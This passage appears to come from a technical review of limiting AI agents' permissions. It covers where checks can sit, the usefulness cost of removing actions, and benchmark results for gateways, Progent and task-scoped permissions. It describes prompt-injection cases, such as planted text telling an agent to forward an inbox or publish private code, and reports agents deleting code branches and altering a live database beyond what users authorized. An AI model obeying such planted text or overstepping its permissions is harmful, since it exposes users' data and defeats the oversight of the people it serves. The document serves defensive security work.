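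Removal requires this principle because a check can refuse only the actions that reach it. If one unchecked route to an effect remains, the guarantee fails completely, however many other routes the company has closed. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorized use is hard to prove because it is a negative requirement, so the proof must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. They warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

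Designers must also decide where to put the checks. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that conventional computers can enforce rules at several layers, from the hardware through the operating system to the network. Agents usually go straight from a request in ordinary language to a tool call, and checking only the tool calls can leave gaps. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared the decisions of several controls with a record from the operating system's kernel and confirmed that coverage depends on where a check is placed, although they tested only some of the ways an agent can act.

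To remove an effect, the company needs to mediate only the routes that lead to it. To stop all external communication, it can put its checks at the boundary between its systems and the outside world, and it doesn't have to check each calculation. To stop email to some clients but not others, it needs a check at a point where the recipient is visible.

### Four places to remove an action

| Place | Information available there | What the guarantee assumes |
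|---|---|---|
| Tool list shown to the model | Names and descriptions of tools | The application also refuses calls to tools that are not on the list |
| Check on each call | The tool, its inputs, and possibly the user and earlier steps | Every route to the effect passes through the check |
| Credential behind the tool | The account, the operation and the resource | No other credential within the agent's reach allows the operation |
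| Operating-system or network isolation | Programs, files and connections, usually without their meaning | The boundary holds, and nothing the agent may contact will pass information across it |

The tool list is the easiest place to make a change, since the developer supplies it with the request. But the list only determines which tools are described to the model. If a developer working from OpenAI's sample code deleted `send_email` from the list but left it in the function that matches names to code, a call to `send_email` would still run.

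Checking each call provides the most detail about what the agent is trying to do. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, sits between the agent and its tool servers and applies fixed rules to every tool call, according to Toyoda and colleagues. Such a gateway receives the full request, so it can distinguish an email to an approved client from an email to a stranger, but it has no information about actions that don't pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues report that some outside agent providers supply only logs of completed steps. An organization that uses such a service can detect a forbidden action afterwards but can't prevent it.

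With a credential, the service that receives the request allows or refuses it. A refusal applies to any program that presents the credential, including one the agent wrote, so for agents that run code this is a stronger control than the tool list. But the mail server may receive no information about who requested the task or what the agent read earlier. It can restrict access only as narrowly as the credential does, and an account that several tools share has all the rights that any of them needs. The open files in the `cat` example are about as narrow as a credential can be, since each gives access to a single file.

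Isolation covers whole programs, whatever tools they use. ActPlane, which Toyoda and colleagues used in their tests, enforces rules on agents from inside the operating system's kernel. Monitoring at that level can observe nearly everything an agent's programs do, but its records don't include the content of messages, and they mix in activity from unrelated programs. A rule at this level can forbid all connections to outside addresses, but it can't easily distinguish a revenue report from a delivery notice. Most agents need some connections to work, and each one must be examined just as a tool would be.

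The company could delete the mail function from the application, give the assistant's tools no account on the mail server, and block network connections to everything except a few internal systems. Even with all three measures, the assistant could email customers through the messaging system, because it has permission to contact that system, which sends mail from its own account over its own connection. To close that gap, the company would have to change the messaging system or restrict what it accepts from the assistant.

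### When "this agent cannot do X" is justified

The evidence that a claim needs depends on how broad X is.

| Claim about the assistant | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It cannot call the mail tool | The application refuses the tool on every call, and the assistant cannot change the application or its settings |
| It cannot cause the company's mail server to send an external email | The server rejects every credential that the assistant, its code and its tools can use, and no other program or agent will send such an email on its behalf |
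| It cannot communicate outside the company | No chain of permitted contacts leads from the assistant to an outside system, or reviewed code blocks every chain that does |
| It cannot cause financial data to leave the company | The previous condition holds, and nobody who receives the data from the assistant passes it on |

Each claim should also state its date and the configuration it covers. A new tool, a broader credential or another agent with access to the same folder could make it false without any change to the assistant. Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval procedures change. The claims assume that the enforcement software works as designed. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert and side channels, through which programs can pass information in ways the system's rules don't describe, so a negative result from their kind of analysis doesn't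 rule out communication through those channels.

Controlling the assistant's outgoing actions isn't enough to support the last claim in the table. If the assistant posts last quarter's margins to the sales team, a salesperson can forward them to a client, and the assistant will have contributed to the disclosure without contacting anyone outside the company. The company could make the claim safely if it instead removed "read financial data" and kept the figures from reaching the assistant some other way, because the assistant would then have no figures to disclose.

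## What removal costs in usefulness

If the company removed "read financial data", the report-writing assistant could no longer work out last quarter's margins for the sales team. Of its 100 tasks, 34 involve reading financial data but not sending external email. The removal would prevent 6 disclosures but cause all 34 of these tasks to fail.

The cost of a removal is the value of the legitimate tasks that need the removed action, less what a substitute can recover. An assistant without external email can still draft a message for a person to send, for instance, so the company keeps part of the value and pays with that person's time. If *T* is the set of legitimate tasks that need the action, *uᵢ* is the value of task *i* with the action available, and *sᵢ* is its value with the best substitute, then

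cost = the sum of (*uᵢ* − *sᵢ*) over every task *i* in *T*.

### When removing external email pays

Of the 30 tasks that involve external email, 6 break the company's rule because the assistant reads financial data first. Removing external email prevents those 6 violations but also blocks the 24 tasks that follow the rule.

Suppose a violation does harm *h*, a compliant task has value *u*, a task that breaks the rule has no value, and the company has no substitute for the lost emails. Removal pays when

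6*h* > 24*u*, which means *h* > 4*u*.

If a compliant email is worth $20 to the company, a violation has to do more than $80 of damage on average for removal to be worthwhile. Sending unpublished revenue figures to the wrong investor would probably do that much damage. The rule also forbids sending a client figures the company has already published, which would not do that much.

Removing "read financial data" would prevent the same 6 violations but lose 34 compliant tasks, so it would be worthwhile only when *h* exceeds about 5.7*u*. It would also prevent leaks that removing email would not, such as a colleague forwarding the figures, so a company might choose it for very sensitive data.

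The threshold of 4*u* assumes that nobody sends the emails in the assistant's place. If a person sends the assistant's drafts and this recovers a share *r* of each compliant task's value, the condition becomes *h* > 4(1 − *r*)*u*. With *r* at 0.75, removal is worthwhile once *h* exceeds *u*. But this assumes that the person sends only the 24 compliant drafts. If she also sends the 6 that contain financial data, the company loses some of the assistant's usefulness and prevents no harm.

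### Utility within a risk budget

Kaptein and colleagues describe the same trade-off as an optimization problem for all of an organization's agents together:

maximize E[Σ *u*] while keeping E[Σ *v*] ≤ *B*.

Here E means the expected value, *u* is the value of a completed task, *v* is the probability of a violation at the task's final step, and *B* is the organization's risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means the organization tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. The formula needs both parts because software that blocks every task would meet the limit but produce no utility.

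When this is applied to the assistant's 100 tasks, each compliant task counts as 1, each rule-breaking task counts as 0, and a refused email does not count as a violation.

| Choice | Value of completed tasks | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all six action types | 94 | 6 |
| Remove external email | 70 | 0 |
| Remove reading of financial data | 60 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 6 or more violations for the batch, the company should allow everything. With a budget of 0, it should remove external email, unless it can check each email against the steps before it. With a budget of 3, it could allow external email on a random half of the tasks, for an expected value of 82. Raising the budget by one violation allows 4 more compliant tasks, which is the 4 in *h* > 4*u*. A company that sets its budget to 0 acts as if the harm from one violation outweighs the value of four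 compliant tasks.

The budget counts all violations equally, so a leaked forecast counts the same as a leaked lunch order. Kaptein and colleagues say it would be simple to weight each kind of violation separately. They ran no experiments, and they leave each organization to decide how to measure utility.

### How AgentDojo measures the trade-off

Most measurements of this trade-off come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent working tools in a simulated environment and checks what the agent does with them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants text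 promoting that goal in something the agent will read. The 16 banking tasks and 9 banking goals make 144 pairs, and the four areas together have 629.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main measures. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Clean utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task. Researchers often add utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes while the planted text is present.

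It would be a mistake to subtract one percentage from the other. A lower attack success rate helps only on tasks that meet an attack, whereas a loss of clean utility affects all the others. Let *a* be the share of tasks that meet an attack, Δ*A* the fall in attack success and Δ*U* the fall in clean utility. Leaving aside any change in utility under attack, a restriction pays when

*a* × Δ*A* × *h* > (1 − *a*) × Δ*U* × *u*.

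The benchmark supplies Δ*A* and Δ*U*. An organization has to estimate *a*, *h* and *u* for itself.

### A gateway test with two current models

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine and checks each tool call against rules the agent cannot read or change. The test used the banking suite, with 20 pairs of user task and attack per condition. For comparison, the paper also tested spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

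| Model | Condition | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No defence | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No defence | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Neither model completed any of the attacks without the gateway, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. Clean utility fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the gateway allowed payments only to known payees and blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. Kodathala describes this as a net loss of utility.

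The sample is too small to estimate the loss of usefulness well. If one blocked payment lowers the score by 20 points, each model had only five clean tasks. Fable 5 also lost 20 points with spotlighting, which blocks no calls. The zero attack success rates are uncertain too, because an attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The models did propose seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes, which the gateway blocked.

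The gateway also restricted an input (the payee) rather than removing the payment tool. Removing the tool would have blocked payments to known payees too, so it would probably have reduced the agent's usefulness more.

### Tests that remove whole tools

AgentDojo comes with a defence called the tool filter, which removes whole tools. According to *ToolFence* (2026), a model first receives the user's task and the full list of tools and picks the relevant ones, and the agent then works in a fresh conversation with only those tools. Because the filter chooses again for each task, it gives only indirect evidence about how removing tools for every task would affect usefulness.

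Two recent papers report very different losses in usefulness from the filter. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran the filter on the banking suite with gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, using 288 attacked runs and 48 clean ones. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 11.8%, but clean utility fell from 79.2% to 58.3% and utility under attack from 64.9% to 49.7%. They attribute the loss to the filter removing tools that the user's task also needed. With their own gate, which checks individual calls, no attack succeeded and clean utility was 70.8%.

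Shavit rescored published runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 76 tasks from all four suites. In those runs, the filter reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% with no loss of clean utility (67.1% before, 69.7% after). The models and tasks differ between the papers, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. A model that chooses tools better may lose fewer of the ones it needs.

Even the larger loss of usefulness could be worth accepting where attacks are common. If one task in ten faces an attack, the inequality above and Yu and colleagues' figures imply that the filter is worthwhile once *h* exceeds about 5.4*u*. If one task in a thousand does, the threshold rises to about 600*u*.

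The measured loss of usefulness also depends on how researchers count lost tasks. Shavit had a model list the tools that each task should need, then replayed recorded runs against the list. At least 15% of legitimate tasks used a tool that the list omitted. The replay counts each of those as a failure, but a live agent might have found another way to finish, so Shavit warns that the method understates utility. It also overstates security, because an attacked agent might find another way to carry out the attack. The figure of 24 lost tasks in the report-writing example has the same weakness.

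When Shavit stopped applying the list to tools that only read the user's own data, the share of legitimate tasks it blocked fell from 16.2% to 8.8%. Attack success, measured at the step that does the damage, stayed at 9.6%. In nearly all of these attacks, the damage came from writing or sending something, so blocking the earlier reading had stopped legitimate tasks without adding protection. This version of the list would not stop an attack that leaks data through reading alone.

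### Restricting models that already resist attacks

If a model already ignores planted instructions, a restriction seems to block legitimate work without preventing any attacks. Kodathala's banking results and a pilot by Shavit with OpenAI's gpt-5.2 support this objection. In the pilot, the planted text reached the model in all 20 runs, and the model never followed it. Shavit did not test the defended versions, because there were no successful attacks to prevent. When Δ*A* is zero, the restriction has no benefit to offset the lost work, however large *h* is.

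One reply is that both tests used a fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark, whereas a real attacker can revise a text that fails. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to imitate this, using a second model to rewrite the planted text based on which earlier versions worked. The rewritten texts succeeded far more often than the fixed one against many defences that had looked strong, especially those designed to recognize malicious text. Defences that limit the agent's actions generally resisted the attacks better, though some greatly reduced clean utility. Attacks also worked better when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

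This shows that resistance to a fixed attack is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that the newest models would fail, and the largest increases were in models that were already easier to attack.

An organization may also change models. In a separate test, Kodathala ran 15 models on eight attack scenarios and counted a scenario as refused only if the model never proposed the dangerous call in five runs. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models that completed all eight, and the most expensive model refused only half. One model refused a planted instruction in a short text but tried to follow it in every longer one. By contrast, Yu and colleagues ran their gate with two unrelated models, and no attack on the banking suite succeeded with either.

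The objection also concerns only attacks. The 6 violations in the example come from the users' own requests, such as sending an investor the latest revenue figures, so a model that ignored every planted instruction could still commit all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents with no attacker, in which the agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a live database.

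The objection to removing an action is strongest when people need the action often and its misuse does limited harm. If an assistant would break the rule only once in 10,000 tasks, and removing email would prevent 24 compliant tasks in every 100, removal would be justified only if one violation did more harm than 2,400 compliant tasks did good. A company could reasonably keep ordinary email in that case and still remove the ability to delete backups, which few tasks need and which could do enormous damage if misused even once.

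### Human approval as the alternative

With human approval, the assistant can still write external emails, but a person accepts or rejects each one. Suppose the reviewer accepts all 24 compliant emails and rejects a share *c* of the 6 that break the rule. If each compliant email is worth *u* and each rule-breaking email that gets sent does harm *h*, the company gains 24*u* compared with removal and suffers harm of 6(1 − *c*)*h*. Removal is therefore better only when *h* > 4*u*/(1 − *c*).

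| Share of violations the reviewer rejects | Removal is better when |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | *h* > 4.6*u* |
| 50% | *h* > 8*u* |
| 90% | *h* > 40*u* |
| 99% | *h* > 400*u* |

The first row uses the rejection rate from Anthropic's study of paid testers. A reviewer as inattentive as those testers hardly changes the case for removal, but with a careful reviewer, removal is hard to justify except for very harmful actions. The table doesn't include the reviewer's time. If each of the 30 reviews takes time worth a tenth of *u*, every threshold falls by an eighth.

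So a lot depends on whether reviewers stay careful. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests (an earlier Anthropic post gave 93%), which doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

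Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing code from the Copilot agent, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewing code from Devin. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least 5 points, 65% became more lenient. The reviewers' comments suggested that habit was a more likely cause than growing trust in good code, though trust could explain some of the change.

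*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall in both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

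Asking a human reviewer for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and so approves a malicious action that the first reviewer would have caught.

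An experiment on approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant history. The assistant's reviewer would need that history, because the text of an email may not reveal whether the assistant read financial data first. The paper adds that a screen has not succeeded if it leads people to reject everything, because that also blocks legitimate work.

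Some developers use software to do the review. In Anthropic's tests before launch, the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a blocked agent usually has to try again rather than abandon the task. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

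Staffing also limits how much human approval is practical. At an October 2026 event that MeriTalk (2026) covered, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that, after cutbacks, agencies could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor the agents continuously.

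### Why delay leads to broad permissions

A company could remove an agent's access to external email and let employees ask for it back when a task needs it. If each request takes a day, the 24 compliant tasks in every 100 are each delayed by a day. An employee with a client waiting notices the delay at once. The harm from leaving email on may never happen, and if it does, it comes later and may fall on somebody else. After a few requests, the manager has an obvious reason to grant the permission permanently, and nobody has as strong a reason to ask for its removal.

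*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes this problem for a programming assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. To summarize the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrow token would be safer but would not cover the user's next task, repairing some code. A user who has to approve each extension of access is likely to approve a broad one to get on with the work.

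Excess permissions then tend to stay, because most are never used and so cause no visible trouble. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures cover people and ordinary software as well as agents, so the practice of leaving excess permissions in place predates agents.

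Software that learns permissions from past approvals could make the problem worse. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A system that treated those clicks as preferences would give the agent standing permission for actions that a user had approved in a moment of impatience.

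## Fitting permissions to the task

If the company chooses the allowed set separately for each task, it can avoid losing the 24 compliant tasks that need external email. The assistant gets financial data for the 34 tasks that need it without email, external email for the 24 that need it without financial data, and neither for the other 36 compliant tasks. For the 6 tasks that need both, it gets financial data only, so it can prepare the report but can't send it.

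With these task-scoped permissions, the assistant commits no violations and completes all 94 compliant tasks, compared with 70 when the company removes email everywhere. A planted instruction to send an email can succeed on at most 24 tasks, and on those the assistant can't read financial data. No allowed set contains both action types, so the software doesn't have to track what the assistant has already done. The permissions also prevent the assistant from sending an email before reading financial data in the same task, which the company's rule permits, but none of the 100 tasks requires that.

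This is the best case because it assumes that whoever chooses the permissions knows exactly what each task needs and that the assistant carries nothing over from one task to the next.

### Permissions per role, task and step

Few organizations set permissions for each task a person does. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organizations settled for role-based permissions because nobody could keep changing an employee's access for each task. An agent's task usually arrives as text that software can process, so a system can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. It can also withhold all other credentials so that the agent can't misuse them.

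| Permissions set for | Who chooses | Information available | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent or role | An administrator | The job the agent is expected to do | At deployment and at later reviews |
| A task | The person requesting it, or software that often includes a model | The request, the tools and the requester's role | Before the agent starts work |
| A step | Software that often includes a model | All of the above, plus the results of earlier steps | During the task, before an action |

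An organization can use all three. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the organization operating the agent prohibits, and that the organization may offer tools a particular user has no right to use. The set for a task should therefore contain only action types that the organization permits, the user has a right to use and the task calls for.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) that fits an agent's permissions to its task. The person who starts a session declares its purpose, including the resources and action types it may involve. The model has no part in writing this declaration. Before work begins, software confirms that the declaration stays within the agent's existing permissions, so it can narrow them but never widen them.

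### How Progent chooses and updates permissions

Writing a declaration for every task takes effort, and people may not know which tools a task involves. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against written rules and gives most of this work to a language model. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to one recipient. A call goes ahead if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Otherwise, by default, the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and suggests trying another tool or input.

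Progent first checks general rules, which people write to apply to every task. If one of these rules forbids a call, no other rule can permit it. If one allows a call, the call goes ahead even on tasks that don't need it. Task-specific rules decide only the remaining calls.

A model writes the task rules from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside material, so text planted in an email or web page can't influence the first set of rules. During the task, the model can propose changes. It first decides, without seeing the result of a call, whether that call is likely to produce information that matters for permissions. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

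An SMT solver (a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold) then compares the new rules with the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An update that allows any new call is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes many others. Between approvals, the agent's set of available calls can therefore shrink but not grow, whatever the model proposes.

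In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. Somebody has to approve this change because it expands the agent's permissions. The lookup then returns the account name "alice", and the model limits Slack messages to that recipient. This restriction takes effect at once.

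One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model isn't fooled, it proposes no change and the forwarding call matches no rule. If it is fooled, it proposes allowing external email, and the solver sends that proposal to the approver.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the task rules. The general rules, which they wrote by hand, allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools and forbade nothing. In the main test, Progent automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent maintained its utility both with and without attacks.

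| What happens to the first rules | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| They stay the same throughout the task | 2.5% |
| Narrowings apply and expansions are refused | Below 1.0% |
| All updates apply | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first rules, probably because many of the benchmark's tasks state their goal clearly. The last row assumes a reviewer who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients, so it doesn't measure how ordinary users behave. Reviewers would have had few decisions to make, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

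On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% without any general rules. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules blocked these attacks too.

The size of these reductions is now mainly of historical interest, because they were measured on GPT-4o, which often followed planted instructions. When Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, as the agent, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. If a newer model already resists all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, Progent cannot reduce attack success on that benchmark any further.

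Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the tool calls a task needs, such as text on a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one product over another. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo's travel tasks before testing.

### A comparison on the same tasks

Muruaga compared Progent with APC using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither system let an attack succeed. Their utility under attack was also similar:

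| Condition | Banking | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.8% | 96.2% |
| Progent | 59.7% | 88.5% |
| APC, with simulated human approval | 58.8% | 86.7% |

Progent's utility, weighted by the number of cases, was 1.6 percentage points higher, within the 2-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for calling the systems equivalent. Both scored roughly 8 to 10 points below the undefended agent. However, that baseline comes from the APC tests, and Progent ran in separate software.

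The comparison is weak evidence about model-written permissions, because it used handwritten rules and a version of Progent from before the solver check was added. Muruaga ran it only twice on each group of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have resisted many of the attacks on its own, so the zeros don't show how much either system contributed.

Muruaga also tested APC without relying on the model to resist attacks, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model. Checking calls against the declared purpose cut the success rate of attacks that delete something from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that alter records or create false ones from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker used the same kind of action as the task. For instance, if a user asks for a calendar event, permission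 to create events also covers the attacker's event. Finer rules on inputs, such as Progent's, could block some of these calls.

### When the allowed set changes during a task

Task-scoped permissions add the task *T* to the fixed-permission formula, so the allowed set is Allowed(*A*, *T*). This set stays the same whatever the agent does during the task. If software updates the set based on what the agent has read or done, the set becomes Allowed(*A*, *T*, *P*), where *P* is the execution path. The permissions then depend on the path, even if each check still just looks up a call in a list.

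In the Slack example, the agent could send a message to Bob after the first expansion. Once the lookup returns "alice", the rules forbid that message, even though neither the message nor the user's request has changed.

A set that stays fixed for the whole task keeps the simpler guarantee that no path will include any other action type. If the set can change but the system refuses every expansion, the first set remains an upper limit:

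*A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ *A*(*P*₃) ⊇ …

Any permission missing from the initial set stays unavailable throughout the task, unless the system can approve additions. In that case, the guarantee holds only until the first approval, and after that the agent's limits depend on the judgement of whoever approved each addition.

### Exposing risky tools only when needed

After an agent proposes a call, Progent decides whether it may run. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) suggests making risky tools available to the agent only when the task requires them. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, exposes a risky tool only if it lies on a route to the user's goal and the agent is authorized to use it.

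The method needs a description of every tool that states which facts must hold before the tool can run, which facts it establishes, how risky it is, and what authorization it requires. At each step, software searches for the route from the current facts to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The organization chooses λ, the weight given to risk, which the paper sets to 2 by default. A single high-risk step then scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a safer route of four low-risk steps scores 4. With λ at 0, the software would choose the high-risk step because it would score only 1.

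The agent can then use only the next tool or tools on the chosen route. If the next tool is risky and lacks authorization, the software offers a tool that can obtain the authorization, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no trusted tool can supply it, the agent can't take any risky action. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the sending tool never appears, because sending isn't on any route to a summary.

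Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, which has 100 tools and simulated results. They ran attacks on 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it, and wrote three versions of the planted text for each task. With an earlier method that exposes tools only when they are causally necessary, without considering risk, the agent made the attacker's call in 25% of trials. Adding the risk and authorization checks reduced this to 0% for all seven language models tested, and the models still completed every task that required authorization. The extra steps increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by about 17%.

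All seven models had identical results largely because of the design. The earlier method exposed the risky tool at the moment of the attack in 20 of the 80 tasks, which explains its 25% attack success rate. The new method never exposed the tool, so no model could call it. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorization in a test with a scripted agent, attack success returned to 25%.

Authorization was also easy to obtain in the benchmark, where reading an email was enough to approve deleting it. A company would probably want stronger evidence. Iyer and Babu haven't tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo, which they call the most important next step for establishing whether the results generalize.

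### Giving permissions a price

The methods above restrict the agent without giving its planner (usually the model that chooses its actions) a measure of how much access each option would use. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each additional permission uses part of a budget that refills over time, and the planner can compare these amounts before choosing. The organization's security staff also define combinations of access that the agent may never have.

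The price per minute is

*s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all the extra permissions the agent holds.

The weight *w* reflects how much a permission can change, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Suppose the organization forbids combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Then *s* is 1.5 once the session has involved one of these and 3 once it has involved two, and the system refuses the third.

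In a worked example, an agent has to repair code in a public repository, and its session already includes untrusted text. The agent is charged 1.5 units a minute for permission to read the code, and 12 units a minute once it adds permission to write. If it reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and then gives up both permissions, the total is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. If it took both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, the total would be 240 units.

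The same example includes an attack in which planted text tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget runs out after the agent has gained read access to eight private repositories. The ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing the code, and it still applies after read access expires because the session has already involved private data. The ban would also stop an owner from legitimately moving private code into a public repository, unless the system provided an exception.

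These figures come from a short simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They have not run any experiments, and they say it is an open question whether planners would respond to the prices. The ban and the budget limits don't depend on the planner's response, because separate software enforces them.

### Errors in model-written permissions

A model that sets permissions for each task may choose the wrong ones. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's choices with reference labels for 60 synthetic records. The model's decisions on individual permissions matched the labels 97.1% of the time, or 98.8% after reviewers resolved disagreements about the labels. In most of the remaining errors, the model denied a permission that the task needed, which happened at a rate of 4.4%.

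Small errors add up across a set of permissions. If a model made six independent decisions for each of the assistant's tasks, one for each action type, it would get the whole set right for about 93% of tasks at the higher accuracy and 84% at the lower one. The assistant would still complete more of the company's tasks with task-scoped permissions than with a complete ban on external email, as long as wrongful denials caused fewer than 24 (about 26%) of the 94 compliant tasks to fail.

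Excessive grants are harder to notice, but an organization can limit the damage they cause by setting an outer boundary on permissions that the model can't change. For example, if a company rule forbids granting access to financial data and external email for the same task, a model that wrongly requests both can't receive them together.

Models may do better if they only have to choose among suitable policies. *ceLLMate* (2025) reports that current reasoning models select least-privilege policies for browser tasks with high accuracy. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that instead predicts what a user would approve. Its predictions were correct 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, but 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a user's earlier choices. The paper's user study also found that people still grant more access than necessary,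 so even a perfect prediction could give an agent too much access.

### Manipulation of the model that writes permissions

An attacker might also target the model that chooses the permissions. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) argues that a model that must write and enforce rules during a task is still exposed to planted text. The paper's system enforces rules fixed before the agent reads any such text. With ideal rules, the system stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the agent's utility fell moderately in three of the four groups of tasks.

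Fixing the rules early works only if the request is trustworthy, which Shi and colleagues assume. If a user pasted a suspicious web page into the request, the model would read the attacker's text while choosing the permissions.

The solver check prevents a manipulated model from adding permissions during a task without approval. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updates, such as planted text telling the model to allow every tool. Attack success rose only slightly, even with automatic approval. But the solver only compares new rules with old ones, so it can't detect that the first set was too broad. It also can't stop a human from approving an update carelessly.

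### Tasks that do not reveal their needs

Some requests don't contain enough information for anyone to choose the right permissions. Ma and colleagues distinguish fully specified requests, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, from requests that leave some inputs open, such as paying a bill whose amount and recipient are in a file. The hardest requests, such as working through a to-do list, leave the actions themselves open.

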